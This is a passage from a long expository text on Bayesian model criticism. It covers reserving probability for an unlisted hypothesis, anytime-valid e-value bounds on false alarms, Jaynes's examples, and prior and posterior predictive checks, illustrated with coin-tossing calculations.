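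Very low probabilities depend most on the list of theories being complete. With equal weights, the model gives a median probability of 0.08 for the large language models of 2024 and 0.006 for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. For a rough calculation, suppose Theory X had a weight of 20% and, because it makes no predictions, left the prior of one in six unchanged. The probability for the language models would rise only to about 0.10, but the probability for ELIZA would rise to about 0.04, more than six times the original.

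## How evidence raises and lowers the reserved probability

The effect of data on the reserved probability is easiest to follow in odds. With $r$, $q(y)$ and $m(y)$ as before, dividing the state's posterior by the list's posterior gives

$$\frac{P(\text{none}\mid y)}{P(\text{list}\mid y)}=\frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{q(y)}{m(y)} .$$

The posterior odds of "none of the above" against the list are the prior odds multiplied by a Bayes factor. This factor is the probability of the data under "none of the above" divided by their probability under the list as a whole.

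### The coin with 5% in reserve

Suppose the reasoner reserves a probability of 0.05 for none of the above and gives 0.475 to each of the coin models, A (heads probability 0.2) and B (0.4). The none-of-the-above hypothesis gives equal weight to every possible heads probability. The starting odds that it is true, rather than A or B, are 1 to 19.

| Result | Ratio $q(y)/m(y)$ | Reserved probability |
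|---|---|---|
| No tosses yet | 1 | 5% |
| 14 heads in 20 | 19.6 | 51% |
| 28 heads in 40 | 557 | 97% |
| 8 heads in 20 | 0.47 | 2.4% |
| 16 heads in 40 | 0.38 | 1.9% |

A result of 14 heads in 20 tosses is 9.8 times as probable under the none-of-the-above hypothesis as under B, and 19.6 times as probable as under the list as a whole. The second ratio is twice the first because half the list's weight was on A, which gave this result a far lower probability than B did.

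The same ratio is the product of one factor per toss. Before the first toss, the list gives heads a probability of 0.3 and the state gives it 0.5, so a head multiplies the odds by 5/3 and a tail multiplies them by 5/7. After 14 heads in 20 tosses, the state gives heads a probability of 0.68, while the list's probability has risen only to 0.40, so another head would multiply the odds by 1.7.

The last two rows show the expected numbers of heads under B. Because the state's predictions move closer to B's as tosses accumulate, the second batch of 20 tosses lowers the reserved probability only from 2.4% to 1.9%.

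### How often a correct list causes a false alarm

A reasoner who checks the reserved probability after every toss has many chances to be misled. This is a known problem with ordinary significance tests, which report a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis under test is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes that checking a p-value repeatedly and stopping when it drops below 0.05 raises the false-alarm rate well above 5%. Fowlie (2021) points out in *Derivation of Kerridge’s law* that a researcher with enough patience can get a p-value as small as they like.

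The ratio $q/m$ doesn't have this problem. Suppose the data really come from the list, with A and B each equally likely to be the source. The first toss then lands heads with probability 0.3, and the expected value of the ratio after it is

$$0.3\times\frac{0.5}{0.3}+0.7\times\frac{0.5}{0.7}=1 .$$

The list's probabilities cancel in the same way at every later toss, so the ratio's expected next value always equals its present one. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) recounts that Jean Ville brought martingales into probability theory in his 1939 thesis and explained them through betting. Here the ratio is the current wealth of a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets against the list at odds that are fair if the list is right.

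Ville's inequality limits such a bettor's chance of ever making a large gain. For a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1, the probability of ever reaching $b$ is at most $1/b$. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example of a player of fair games, who has at most an even chance of ever doubling their money.

For the reserved probability to reach 0.5 from 0.05, the ratio has to reach 19. If the list is right, the chance that this ever happens is therefore at most 1/19, or 5.3%, however long the tossing continues. For a starting reserve $r$ and an alarm level $t$ above it,

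$$P(\text{reserve ever reaches }t\mid\text{list})\le\frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{1-t}{t} .$$

If 5% is held in reserve and the alarm is set at 90%, the bound is 1/171. Fowlie derives the same bound from D. Kerridge's 1963 result on how often the posterior probability of a true hypothesis can ever fall below a given level.

Statisticians now state such guarantees in terms of e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. An e-process keeps this property whenever the reasoner stops, as long as the decision to stop uses only the data so far. The ratio $q/m$ is an e-process for the list, so watching the reserved probability amounts to a test that stays valid under continuous monitoring. The guarantee requires a proper prior on the state, one whose total probability is 1. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026)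 warns that a flat prior over an unlimited range leaves the Bayes factor undefined, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The bound is an average over the list. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, show why this matters using a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder. Rouder simulated 40,000 experiments, stopping each one when the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with odds near a given value, the two hypotheses had produced the data in about that proportion. But Rouder drew the unknown quantities from the same prior that the analysis used. De Heide and Grünwald show that the odds can stop matching the proportion when one fixed value produces all the data.

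For the coin, the list's likelihood is never less than half of B's, so if B is the true model, the chance of a false alarm is still at most 2/19. In general, the bound for a single listed model is the average bound divided by that model's share of the list's initial weight. The bound therefore gives almost no protection if the true model started with 1% of the weight, or if the true value of an adjustable parameter was considered unlikely. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) identifies some exceptions, such as an unknown scale of measurement with a suitable prior, for which the guarantee holds at every value.

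Five heads in a row at the start cause a false alarm if B is true, because they raise the reserved probability to 62%, and B produces such a run about 1% of the time. The run also shows why the actual false-alarm rate is usually lower than the bound, since the ratio jumps from 14.7 to 31.6 on the fifth head without ever equalling the threshold of 19. In *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026) split the gap between the bound and the actual rate into separate terms. A ratio like this one has two, the average overshoot and the average ratio contributed by runs that haven't yet reached the threshold. The second equals the probability that the alarm would not have sounded by that point if the none-of-the-above state were true. Designers who can calculate these terms can lower the threshold and detect errors sooner without exceeding their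 chosen false-alarm rate.

If the list is correct, evidence also tends to lower the reserved probability. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* proves that the expected posterior of the true state is never below its prior. Here, the first toss lowers the reserved probability from 5% to an average of 4.96%, although the average odds are still exactly 1 to 19. A few runs with very high odds keep the average odds from falling, but they raise the average probability less because a probability can't exceed 1.

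### How long detection takes

If the true heads probability is 0.7, B loses 0.184 nats (units of natural logarithm) per toss against the truth. The state doesn't know the bias in advance, though, and has to pay to learn it. For 14 heads in 20 the account, in nats, is:

- 3.68 gained because B predicts badly (20 tosses at 0.184 each)
- 1.39 lost because the state spread its weight over every bias
- 0.69 gained because the list spent half its weight on A

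The total is 2.98, just above the 2.94 (the logarithm of 19) at which the state reaches even odds. If the state had predicted a heads probability of 0.7 from the start, 13 tosses would have been enough.

Luck has a large effect on the reserved probability at this sample size. A coin with a bias of 0.7 often gives 12 or 16 heads in 20 flips instead of 14. The reserved probability is 12% after 12 heads and 95% after 16.

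No cleverer test could be much faster. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, consider tests that are certain to detect a wrong list eventually and have a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$ under each listed model. They prove that the average number of observations before detection is at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D},$$

where $D$ is the divergence of the closest listed model from the truth. With $\alpha=2/19$ and $D=0.184$, that is about 12 tosses. The delay depends on the *best* model on the list, so a list with one nearly correct entry takes longest to expose. If the true bias were 0.5 instead of 0.7, $D$ would be 0.020 and the minimum would be 110 tosses. The broad average would need about 230 at a steady 50% of heads, because learning the bias more precisely also costs more.

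The initial reserve matters less than one might expect. The next table assumes that a steady 70% of tosses land heads.

| Initial reserve | Most frequent false alarm at 50%, averaged over the list | Tosses until the reserve passes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | about 16 |
| 5% | 5.3% | about 20 |
| 1% | 1.0% | about 30 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | about 44 |

Cutting the reserve a hundredfold requires 28 extra tosses, because each toss multiplies the odds while the reserve affects them only once. For a reasoner who can collect plenty of data, a small reserve is an easy way to avoid false alarms.

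A broader state can similarly need more data to gain probability. A state that averages only over biases from 0.5 to 1 puts less weight on biases that fit the data poorly, and the same 14 heads in 20 would raise its probability from 5% to 66%. But if the true bias were 0.05, that narrow state would predict even worse than A, and its probability would fall. Now suppose the state divides its weight evenly among 100 families of pattern, of which "some fixed bias" is one. It then starts $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, behind a state that covers only fixed biases and needs about 25 more tosses to make up the difference, but it can also detect 99 other kinds of error.

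### A pattern with the right number of heads

The broad average also misses the pattern if a machine produces the tosses by repeating HTHTT forever, as it did with the strictly alternating coin. Two tosses in five are heads, exactly the frequency that B predicts, so the reserved probability falls as it would if B were true. It drops from 5% to 2.4% after 20 tosses, 1.3% after 100 and 0.4% after 1,000. Yet B is badly wrong, since a hypothesis that predicted the repeating pattern would give the first 20 tosses about 700,000 times the probability that B gives them.

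The failure occurs because A, B and the broad average are all exchangeable, meaning that each gives the same probability to every reordering of a sequence. The ratio $q/m$ therefore depends only on how many heads there are. More data can't help, because the probability an exchangeable state gives to a sequence never depends on the order of the tosses. The reserved probability measures whether the state predicts better than the list, and here the reasoner could easily mistake a fall in that probability for evidence that the list is right.

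The state can detect this pattern only if its prediction for each toss depends on the previous toss. One such state estimates two separate frequencies, one for heads after a head and one for heads after a tail, and averages evenly over the possible values of each. In the repeating sequence, a head never follows a head. If this state starts with a reserved probability of 5%, its probability rises to 48% after 20 tosses and 75% after 25.

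*Testing exchangeability* (2021) develops sequential tests that detect this kind of dependence between neighbouring tosses. Such a test has to be valid for every exchangeable source, not just two listed coins. The simple bettor can't meet this requirement and still detect anything, because a nonnegative wealth process that is fair or unfavourable under all exchangeable sources can never increase. The tests therefore use the more general e-processes. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) extends the approach from coin tosses to measurements on a continuous scale. A reasoner could run such a test beside the coin models, but it would check only for effects of order. A pattern that depends on, say, the time of day would need a different test.

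### When surprising data revive a neglected hypothesis

The physicist Edwin Jaynes worked through a different version of the extra hypothesis in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of his textbook on probability. In his example, a factory has eleven machines. On average, one in six widgets from ten of the machines is defective, compared with one in three from the eleventh. An imaginary robot that reasons by Bayes' rule tests widgets from an unlabelled box to decide whether the eleventh machine made them.

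Suppose fifty widgets in a row are defective. With only two hypotheses, the robot concludes with probability $1 - 10^{-14}$ that the box came from the one-in-three machine. No sensible inspector would believe that. Jaynes therefore adds a third hypothesis, with a prior of one in a million, that something went badly wrong and 99% of the widgets are defective.

At first the third hypothesis has almost no effect. Each defective widget makes the bad machine more likely relative to the good ones, and the bad machine's probability rises to about 91% after seven. The third hypothesis starts with a much lower probability but gains faster. The first few defective widgets each multiply its odds by about six, and later ones by about three. After the seventh widget the bad machine's probability starts to fall, and after eleven the third hypothesis is more likely than not. Jaynes compares this hypothesis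 to a fire extinguisher, held in reserve until needed.

The example confirms that sufficiently extreme data can overcome a tiny prior. It also shows the weakness of reserving probability for one specific alternative. Jaynes calculates that the third hypothesis gains probability in the long run only if more than about 79% of the widgets are defective. If half are defective, both original hypotheses are wrong, but the probability of the one-in-three machine keeps rising. In that case, a hypothesis that averaged over all defect rates, with the same one-in-a-million prior, would overtake the one-in-three machine after about 240 widgets.

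Jaynes preferred the specific hypothesis because he thought it would be dangerous for a robot to become sceptical in ways its users couldn't control. It might then reject a true and important report merely because it was startling. He wanted the user to foresee when scepticism would be needed and give the robot a hint. This works for a factory inspector who knows how machines break, but it helps less with the harder problem of detecting mistakes the user can't foresee, which is what a broad state is for.

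Another of his examples, in the section *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* of the same textbook, concerns what happens to the probability once a neglected hypothesis has revived. In a reported experiment, Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly. Chance predicts about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. If chance and telepathy are the only hypotheses, this result gives telepathy a probability of 0.999…, with more than a hundred nines.

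Jaynes remained unconvinced because he could think of many other explanations, such as recording errors, a hidden mirror, unreported bad days and fraud, which he grouped as "deception". These explanations predict the reported score about as well as telepathy does, so the score barely changes the odds between them. Suppose deception has a prior probability of one in a thousand and telepathy one in a million. Once the data have all but ruled out chance, deception has about 99.9% of the probability and telepathy has 0.1%. A higher score would make chance even less probable, but telepathy would stay at about 0.1%.

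A reasoner who lumps telepathy and deception together as "none of the above" would rightly conclude that chance is wrong, but would learn nothing about the alternative from the size of the reserved probability. To learn which alternative is right, the reasoner needs another type of evidence. Jaynes describes how colleagues at first disbelieved his report that a new method of signal analysis improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He and his co-worker convinced them by distributing the program, so that doubters could test it on data they chose.

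### Auxiliary assumptions that absorb the anomaly

So far each listed model has made fixed predictions, but scientific theories usually make predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as how a telescope works or which planets exist. When a prediction fails, the theory's defenders can blame one of these assumptions. In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2018) argues that this can be rational under Bayes' rule and may explain why beliefs often survive contrary evidence.

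His analysis uses a formula by the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let $h$ be the theory, $a$ an auxiliary assumption and $d$ an observation that $h$ and $a$ together rule out. If every other combination makes $d$ certain, then

$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{1-P(a\mid h)}{1-P(a\mid h)\,P(h)}\,P(h) .$$

The theory always loses some probability, but only a little if its auxiliary hypothesis was already doubtful. If the prior is 0.95 for the theory and 0.5 for the auxiliary, the theory's probability drops only to 0.90.

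Even that overstates the damage to the theory when its only rival is a none-of-the-above state, because the formula assumes that every rival makes $d$ certain. A broad state like this one spreads its predictions over many possible observations. The next table shows the reserved probability after one anomaly, starting from 5%, first under the formula's assumption and then for a state that gave the anomaly a probability of only 10%.

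| Probability of the auxiliary, given the theory | Reserve if the state made the anomaly certain | Reserve if the state gave it 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 34% |

In the first row of the last column, an observation that contradicts the theory's standard prediction *lowers* the probability that the theory is wrong. This happens because the theory explains the anomaly perfectly with a different auxiliary assumption, while the vague state does not explain it as well.

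Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, and in 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams explained the discrepancy by an unseen planet. Astronomers found Neptune the following year. Le Verrier then explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed. But the fault was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit without a new planet. The reasoning was the same in both cases, so Le Verrier could not have learned from the first calculation that his second explanation was wrong.

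Gershman argues that people protect theories from anomalies in this way when they consider only a few auxiliary hypotheses plausible and expect each to predict the data almost with certainty. There is some evidence that people think like this. In one experiment, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that a hidden second cause was blocking it, rather than attributing the failures to chance. In another, volunteers chose between two gold mines after hearing that either a bandit or a generous tycoon sometimes swapped the contents. They learned less from a bad result when a bandit might have caused it. Gershman cautions that other theories, including wishful thinking, explain many of the same findings, and that nobody had yet tested the prediction by measuring people's hypotheses, priors and likelihoods separately.

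Whether the reserve grows depends on how often the theory needs a new auxiliary assumption. Suppose each anomaly needs its own assumption with a prior of 1%, and the none-of-the-above hypothesis gives each anomaly a probability of 10%. The reserve rises from 5% to 34%, then 84%, then 98% after three anomalies. Now suppose a single assumption, such as "the instrument is faulty", covers all of them. The 1% prior counts against the theory only once, and the reserve rises to 34% after the first anomaly. The theory and the faulty instrument together predict every later anomaly with certainty, so the reserve falls back to 5% after the second and to 0.5% after the third.

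## Checking a model without naming a rival

The reserved probability depends on a guess about what "something else" predicts. A predictive check doesn't need that guess, because it only tests whether the observed data would be very unusual under a single model.

### Simulate, summarise, compare

The analyst chooses a statistic $T$, a number that summarises a data set, such as the count of heads or the largest measurement. The analyst then simulates many data sets of the same size from the model, calculates $T$ for each one, and sees where the observed value falls among the simulated values. If only 3 of 1,000 simulated data sets have a $T$ at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is about 0.003.

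If the model has adjustable parameters, the analyst also has to decide which parameter values to simulate from. The statistician George Box drew them from the prior. His paper *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) divides a Bayesian model into two factors:

$$p(y,\theta)=p(\theta\mid y)\,p(y).$$

The posterior $p(\theta\mid y)$ serves to estimate the parameters. The other factor, $p(y)$, is the distribution of data that the model predicted in advance, and it serves to criticise the model. Box's prior predictive check calculates

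$$p_{\text{prior}}=\Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y)\big),\qquad y^{\text{rep}}\sim\int p(y^{\text{rep}}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta ,$$

where $y^{\text{rep}}$ is a simulated data set. Box (1982) held that scientists alternate between estimation and criticism. In his view Bayes' rule solves estimation completely and can help to compare models, but its answers are conditional on the model, so the most essential part of criticism needs a frequentist justification.

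Donald Rubin gave the posterior predictive check its formal definition in 1984. It draws the parameters from the posterior:

$$p_{\text{post}}=\Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y)\mid y\big),\qquad y^{\text{rep}}\sim\int p(y^{\text{rep}}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta .$$

In *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996) extended posterior predictive checking to statistics that depend on the unknown parameters as well as the data. They describe the simulated data as what would appear if somebody repeated today's experiment tomorrow with the same unknown parameter values.

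### A score worse than the model promised

A model that gives probabilities also predicts how well it will score. Log loss, a common score, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. In base 2 its unit is the bit. Coin model B, with a heads probability of 0.4, loses 1.32 bits on each head and 0.74 bits on each tail. If B is true, its average loss per toss should be

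$$0.4\times1.32+0.6\times0.74=0.97 .$$

When 20 tosses give 14 heads, B's average loss is 1.15 bits per toss. The standard deviation of a 20-toss average is 0.064 bits, so this loss is about 2.7 standard deviations above the value expected under B. A loss at least this high requires 14 or more heads, which has a probability of 0.65% under B, or about 1 in 155.

A small likelihood meant little earlier because the reasoner had nothing to compare it with. Here the reasoner compares B's score with the scores expected if B were true, without using a rival model in which the heads probability is 0.7. Model A, with a heads probability of 0.2, does far worse because it gives 14 or more heads a probability of about 1 in 540,000.

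Both models on the list therefore fail. It is sensible to declare a list wrong only when every model on it fails its own check, because the chance of a false alarm then doesn't grow with the list. If one of the models is true, a false alarm requires that model to fail, which happens at most 1% of the time with a threshold of 1%.

Comparing a model's average loss with its expected loss can miss some failures. After 2 heads in 20 tosses, B's average loss is only 0.80 bits, which is better than expected, although 2 heads are as far from the expected 8 as 14 are. A score that is too good is therefore a reason to suspect the model, as is one that is too bad. A fair-coin model has a loss of exactly one bit on every toss, so its average loss always equals its expected loss, even after 20 heads in a row.

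### Counting switches

For a coin model with a fixed bias, the log loss depends only on the number of heads, so it can't detect the machine that repeats HTHTT, which the reserved probability also failed to detect. Four repeats give 8 heads in 20 tosses, so B's loss is exactly the loss expected under B.

A better statistic here is the number of switches, which are tosses that differ from the one before. Under B, each of the 19 tosses after the first is a switch with probability $2\times0.4\times0.6=0.48$, so B predicts about 9 switches, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The repeating sequence has 15, and the probability of 15 or more under B is only 0.7%. After 100 tosses, the sequence has 79 switches, while B predicts about 48, a difference of six standard deviations.

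The number of switches is also evidence against every other fixed bias. A coin with any fixed bias makes all 125,970 arrangements of 8 heads and 12 tails equally probable, and only 825 of them have 15 or more switches, so the p-value is 0.65% whatever the bias. This version of the check holds the number of heads constant in the simulations, which the method of Gelman and colleagues allows. The broad none-of-the-above state from the earlier examples is an average over fixed biases, so it fails along with A and B.

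Passing a check is good evidence for a model only if a wrong model would probably have failed it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls this property of a check severity. B passes the head count on the repeating sequence, but the head count doesn't depend on the order of the tosses. A coin with a heads probability of 0.7 averages about 8 switches in 20 tosses, so B would usually pass the switch check on data from that coin. The analyst needs both statistics, and even together they test for only a few of the ways B could be wrong.

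### Which parameter values to simulate

The two formulas can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. Gelman and colleagues consider 100 measurements and a model in which they follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown centre. The prior for the centre is deliberately vague, spread evenly over a range such as −100,000 to 100,000. The measurements average 5.1, and the largest is 8.1. The question is whether 8.1 is too large for the normal model.

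The posterior check simulates data around centres close to 5.1. In 149 of 1,000 simulated data sets, the largest value was above the observed maximum of 8.1, so the p-value is 15% and the model passes. The prior check draws centres from the whole range, so the largest value in nearly every simulated data set is in the thousands, far above 8.1. The data do conflict with the prior, but nobody meant that prior as a forecast, and it hardly affects the estimate.

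The prior check suits models whose priors are meant as serious predictions. It is useless for a vague prior chosen for convenience, and it is undefined for a flat prior over an unlimited range. The posterior check works in both cases, but it uses the same data to fit the model and to test it.

### Using the data twice

Suppose an analyst estimates a quantity from a set of measurements, and the prior carries as much information as the data. The average measurement is 3 standard deviations above the prior's prediction, so the prior check gives a p-value of 0.0013. The posterior check first moves the estimate halfway towards the data, which leaves the average only 1.7 standard deviations above the new prediction and raises the p-value to 0.042.

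The posterior check is conservative: it gives fewer false alarms than its threshold suggests. In this example, a check with a 5% threshold would flag a correct model only about 0.2% of the time. It also misses more errors. When the parameters can completely match the chosen statistic, the check almost never flags the model. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias with a uniform prior, and 20 tosses give 20 heads. Under the fitted model, nearly every toss lands heads, and another run of 20 heads has a probability of 51%.

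*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists three repairs from earlier work. The most direct is to calibrate the p-value by simulation. The analyst generates many data sets from the model, runs the entire check on each, and finds how often a correct model gets a p-value as low as the observed one. In the measurement example, this turns 0.042 back into 0.0013. The analyst has to refit the model to every simulated data set, which may be too slow for a large model.

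M. J. Bayarri and James Berger proposed removing the statistic's information from the posterior before checking. If $t$ is the observed value of the statistic, their partial posterior is

$$p(\theta\mid y\setminus t)\;\propto\;\frac{p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(t\mid\theta)} .$$

For the coin with an unknown bias, the number of heads contains all the information in the tosses about the bias. Dividing it out leaves the uniform prior, under which all 21 possible head counts are equally likely, so the p-value for 20 heads in 20 tosses is 1/21, or 4.8%, instead of 51%. The repair is most useful for a statistic such as the largest measurement, because the other measurements can still be used to estimate the parameters. But the analyst needs the distribution of the statistic for every parameter value, which can be hard to calculate.

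The third repair is to fit the model to part of the data and check it on the rest. Population predictive checks do this to test whether the fitted model would predict a new sample from the same population, using the held-out data as that sample. Splitting the measurements in half happens to give a p-value of 0.042 again, but this time a correct model would produce a value this low 4.2% of the time. The check is much weaker than the calibrated one, which gave 0.0013 from the same data.

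Splitting is also difficult when observations depend on each other, as in a time series or a map. If the data come in groups, the analyst can instead simulate new groups from the model and compare them with the real ones. Gelman (2007), in *Comment*, thought this check and one based on cross-validation were both good ideas.

Conservatism matters less to an analyst exploring a model than to one who wants an automatic alarm. Gelman and Shalizi point out that the posterior p-value is a valid probability within the model and no harder to interpret than any other. But an alarm designer also needs to know how often the alarm will sound when the model is correct, and an uncalibrated posterior check doesn't provide that rate.

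### Newer detection methods

The method that Liu and colleagues developed compares two ways of fitting the same model. An ordinary Bayesian posterior rates each parameter value by how well it predicts all the data on its own. A predictively oriented posterior blends the predictions of many parameter values and rates the blend. If $Q$ is a distribution over parameter values and $Q_0$ is the prior, the two posteriors minimise

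$$\text{Bayesian: }\;-\sum_i\int\log p_\theta(y_i)\,dQ(\theta)+D(Q\,\|\,Q_0),$$

$$\text{predictive: }\;-\sum_i\log\int p_\theta(y_i)\,dQ(\theta)+D(Q\,\|\,Q_0).$$

The only difference is whether the logarithm comes before or after the averaging. If the model is correct, both posteriors should settle on the true parameter value as data accumulate. If it is wrong, the Bayesian posterior still typically settles on one value, while the predictive posterior can keep several values that together predict better than any one of them.

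In one simulation, the model is $y=\theta x^2$ plus noise, with the same $\theta$ for every observation. The true multiplier varies between observations, with mean 5 and standard deviation 3. The Bayesian posterior concentrates on a single multiplier, while the predictive posterior stays spread out.

Variational gradient descent finds both posteriors by moving a small set of parameter values, 20 in the simulations, step by step towards the minimum. The test then measures the gap between the two posteriors' predictions. To estimate how large a gap a correct model would produce, it simulates datasets from the fitted model and refits both posteriors to each one. At a 5% threshold, the test rejects the model if the observed gap is larger than 95% of the simulated gaps.

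The test rejected the wrong model in all three basic regression problems, even when Liu and colleagues changed the weight on the prior by a factor of eight in either direction. As the number of observations rose from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, the gap for a wrong model stayed about the same while the gaps for correct models usually shrank, so more data made detection easier. More parameters made detection harder, although the test could still reject a wrong model with 50 parameters. The plots show only one data set for each setting, so they don't measure how often detection succeeds. Liu and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate approaches the chosen threshold for models that are linear in their parameters. The proof assumes that the gap shrinks slowly enough under a correct model, and they leave open when this holds.

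They also tried the comparison on a problem where repeated refitting would be too slow. Seismologists estimate the speed of waves underground from travel times between sensors. The simulated test used 256 travel times from 16 sensors to estimate the speed in 441 cells. The two posteriors looked almost identical when the sensor positions were right but clearly differed when they were wrong, and the Bayesian one was then overconfident near the sensors. Running both took only twice as long as running one, but the comparison was by eye and had no false-alarm rate.

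This method can detect an error only if blending the model's own versions improves its predictions. It would miss both faults in the coin examples. Any blend of A and B gives heads a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, so after 14 heads in 20 the best blend puts almost all its weight on B, and the two posteriors are nearly the same. The method would miss the HTHTT machine because the calculation treats the tosses as independent. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a posterior predictive check doesn't need that assumption.

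Some scientific models are simulators whose likelihood nobody can calculate, such as a program that imitates an epidemic. Kelly and colleagues describe the simplest way to fit one. The analyst draws parameter values from the prior, runs the simulator, reduces the output to a few summary numbers, and keeps the values whose summaries are close enough to those of the real data.

The share of simulations that come close to the real data can serve as a rough check on the model. Suppose the simulator tosses a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the real data are HTHTT repeated four times. If the only summary is the number of heads, 1 simulation in 21 matches. If the analyst adds the number of switches between heads and tails, only about 1 in 4,000 matches both. If the data were an ordinary sequence with 8 heads and 10 switches, about 1 in 115 would match both.

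Even a correct simulator can produce a low share, because it rarely matches a long list of summaries. To check for this, the analyst can run the same procedure on simulated data and compare the shares. One remedy that Kelly and colleagues review is to use adjustment parameters, which add a correction to the simulator's output. If each summary has its own correction and the data move one of them far from zero, the simulator probably can't reproduce that summary.

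### Does a rejection need an alternative?

Gelman and Shalizi hold that model checking lies outside Bayesian updating and doesn't need a catch-all hypothesis. They reject the idea of adding "none of the above" as another parameter value. Even if someone could calculate its likelihood, they say, adding it would substantially change the posterior, so it would be more than a small technical fix. They prefer what David Cox and David Hinkley called pure significance testing, in which the analyst compares a model's implications directly with the data.

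Their main example from science is Newtonian physics around 1900. Mercury's orbit, the photoelectric effect and the stability of matter had shown that something was wrong before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace Newton's theory. This is compatible with Salmon's remark that scientists rarely give up a theory without a rival, because physicists kept using the theory while knowing it had problems. A model check is meant to reveal such problems.

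They also describe checks from their own field. Gelman and Gary King studied what happens when US states redraw their electoral districts, using a standard model in which redrawing changes one party's advantage by a constant amount. A plot of the data against the fitted lines showed that the lines should not be parallel, which disproved the model before Gelman and King had written down a second one. Redrawing mainly reduced the advantage of whichever party had one.

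Gelman and colleagues fitted a model of a brain scan to 22,464 counts of gamma rays. If the model were right, a standard measure of misfit would almost certainly be below 23,000, but it was about 30,000. They rejected the model and then listed possible causes of the misfit, such as errors in the description of the detectors or more random variation than the model allowed. They write that a consumer can refuse a defective product "even if it is the only item available".

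CBMS-MUM (2012), a set of lecture slides on model checking, takes the opposing view that an analyst with no alternatives can't reject the model. According to the slides, a check is an exploratory step that shows whether to do the hard work of finding alternatives. Gelman and Shalizi quote a stricter version from the statistician Mark Schervish. He argues that if the model covers every distribution the analyst is willing to entertain, rejecting it means giving up probability models altogether. If it doesn't, the analyst should add the missing distributions and calculate the posterior. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can list every distribution that might be correct.

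Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, makes the most specific criticism. He generated 50 points from a gentle curve with occasional extreme values and fitted a straight line with normal noise. The curve was visible in a plot. He defined a statistic for curvature from the two end points and the two middle points. The p-value was 0.116, so the wrong model passed. When he added a curvature term to the model, its estimate was 0.231, with a 95% interval from 0.201 to 0.258, well away from zero.

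Next Kruschke checked the model that had produced the data. He searched the plot for something odd, thought he saw a twist in the extreme values, and built a statistic to measure it. The p-value was 0.032, so by the usual 5% standard he had rejected the true model. He argues that an analyst can keep trying statistics to reject a model, or stop early to keep it. He concludes that the analyst should look at the misfit, write down an expanded model that could explain it, and estimate that model by Bayesian methods.

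The first half of this criticism is weaker than the second. A curvature statistic that uses 4 points out of 50 ignores most of the data, and a better one would probably have detected the curve. The second half is a real problem for anyone who chooses the statistic after seeing the data. It also limits the claim that a check needs no alternative, because choosing a statistic means choosing a way the model might be wrong. The count of switches was a good choice because somebody suspected that the order of tosses might matter. But the analyst doesn't have to say how probable each result would be if the model were wrong in that way.

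The two sides are closer than the argument suggests. Kruschke agrees that posterior probabilities can't show whether the best available model is any good, and Gelman and Shalizi agree that a failed check should lead to an expanded model. In *The humble Bayesian* (2013), Morey, Romeijn and Rouder accept Gelman and Shalizi's criticism of the usual Bayesian account but not their claims about Bayesian confirmation theory. Gelman doesn't check models in order to reject them. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), he says he knows beforehand that essentially all his models are wrong.

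Gelman and Shalizi (2013) concede in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’* that they have no rule for deciding when a discrepancy is large enough to matter. They also ask how an artificial intelligence could do such checks without a "homunculus", a little person inside it who looks at the plots. A program called the Model Discovery Agent now includes its own check, but somebody still has to decide what a program should compare and how large a difference should count.

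### False alarms, sensitivity and repair

If we check the coin only once, after 20 tosses, the two methods can raise the alarm at the same number of heads. B fails a one-sided check at the 1% level if there are 14 or more heads. A reasoner who starts with 5% probability in reserve, and raises the alarm when that probability reaches 50%, also needs 14 or more heads. Both alarms go off 0.65% of the time if B is true and 61% of the time if the heads probability is 0.7.

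If the reasoner checks after every toss, Ville's inequality still limits the false-alarm rate for the reserved probability, but not for an ordinary check. Trying many statistics also raises the false-alarm rate, since 20 independent checks at 1% give at least one false alarm 18% of the time. Gelman and colleagues see no need to correct for this because they use checks to describe different aspects of a model's fit, but a program that discards its list of candidate models whenever a check fails does need the correction.

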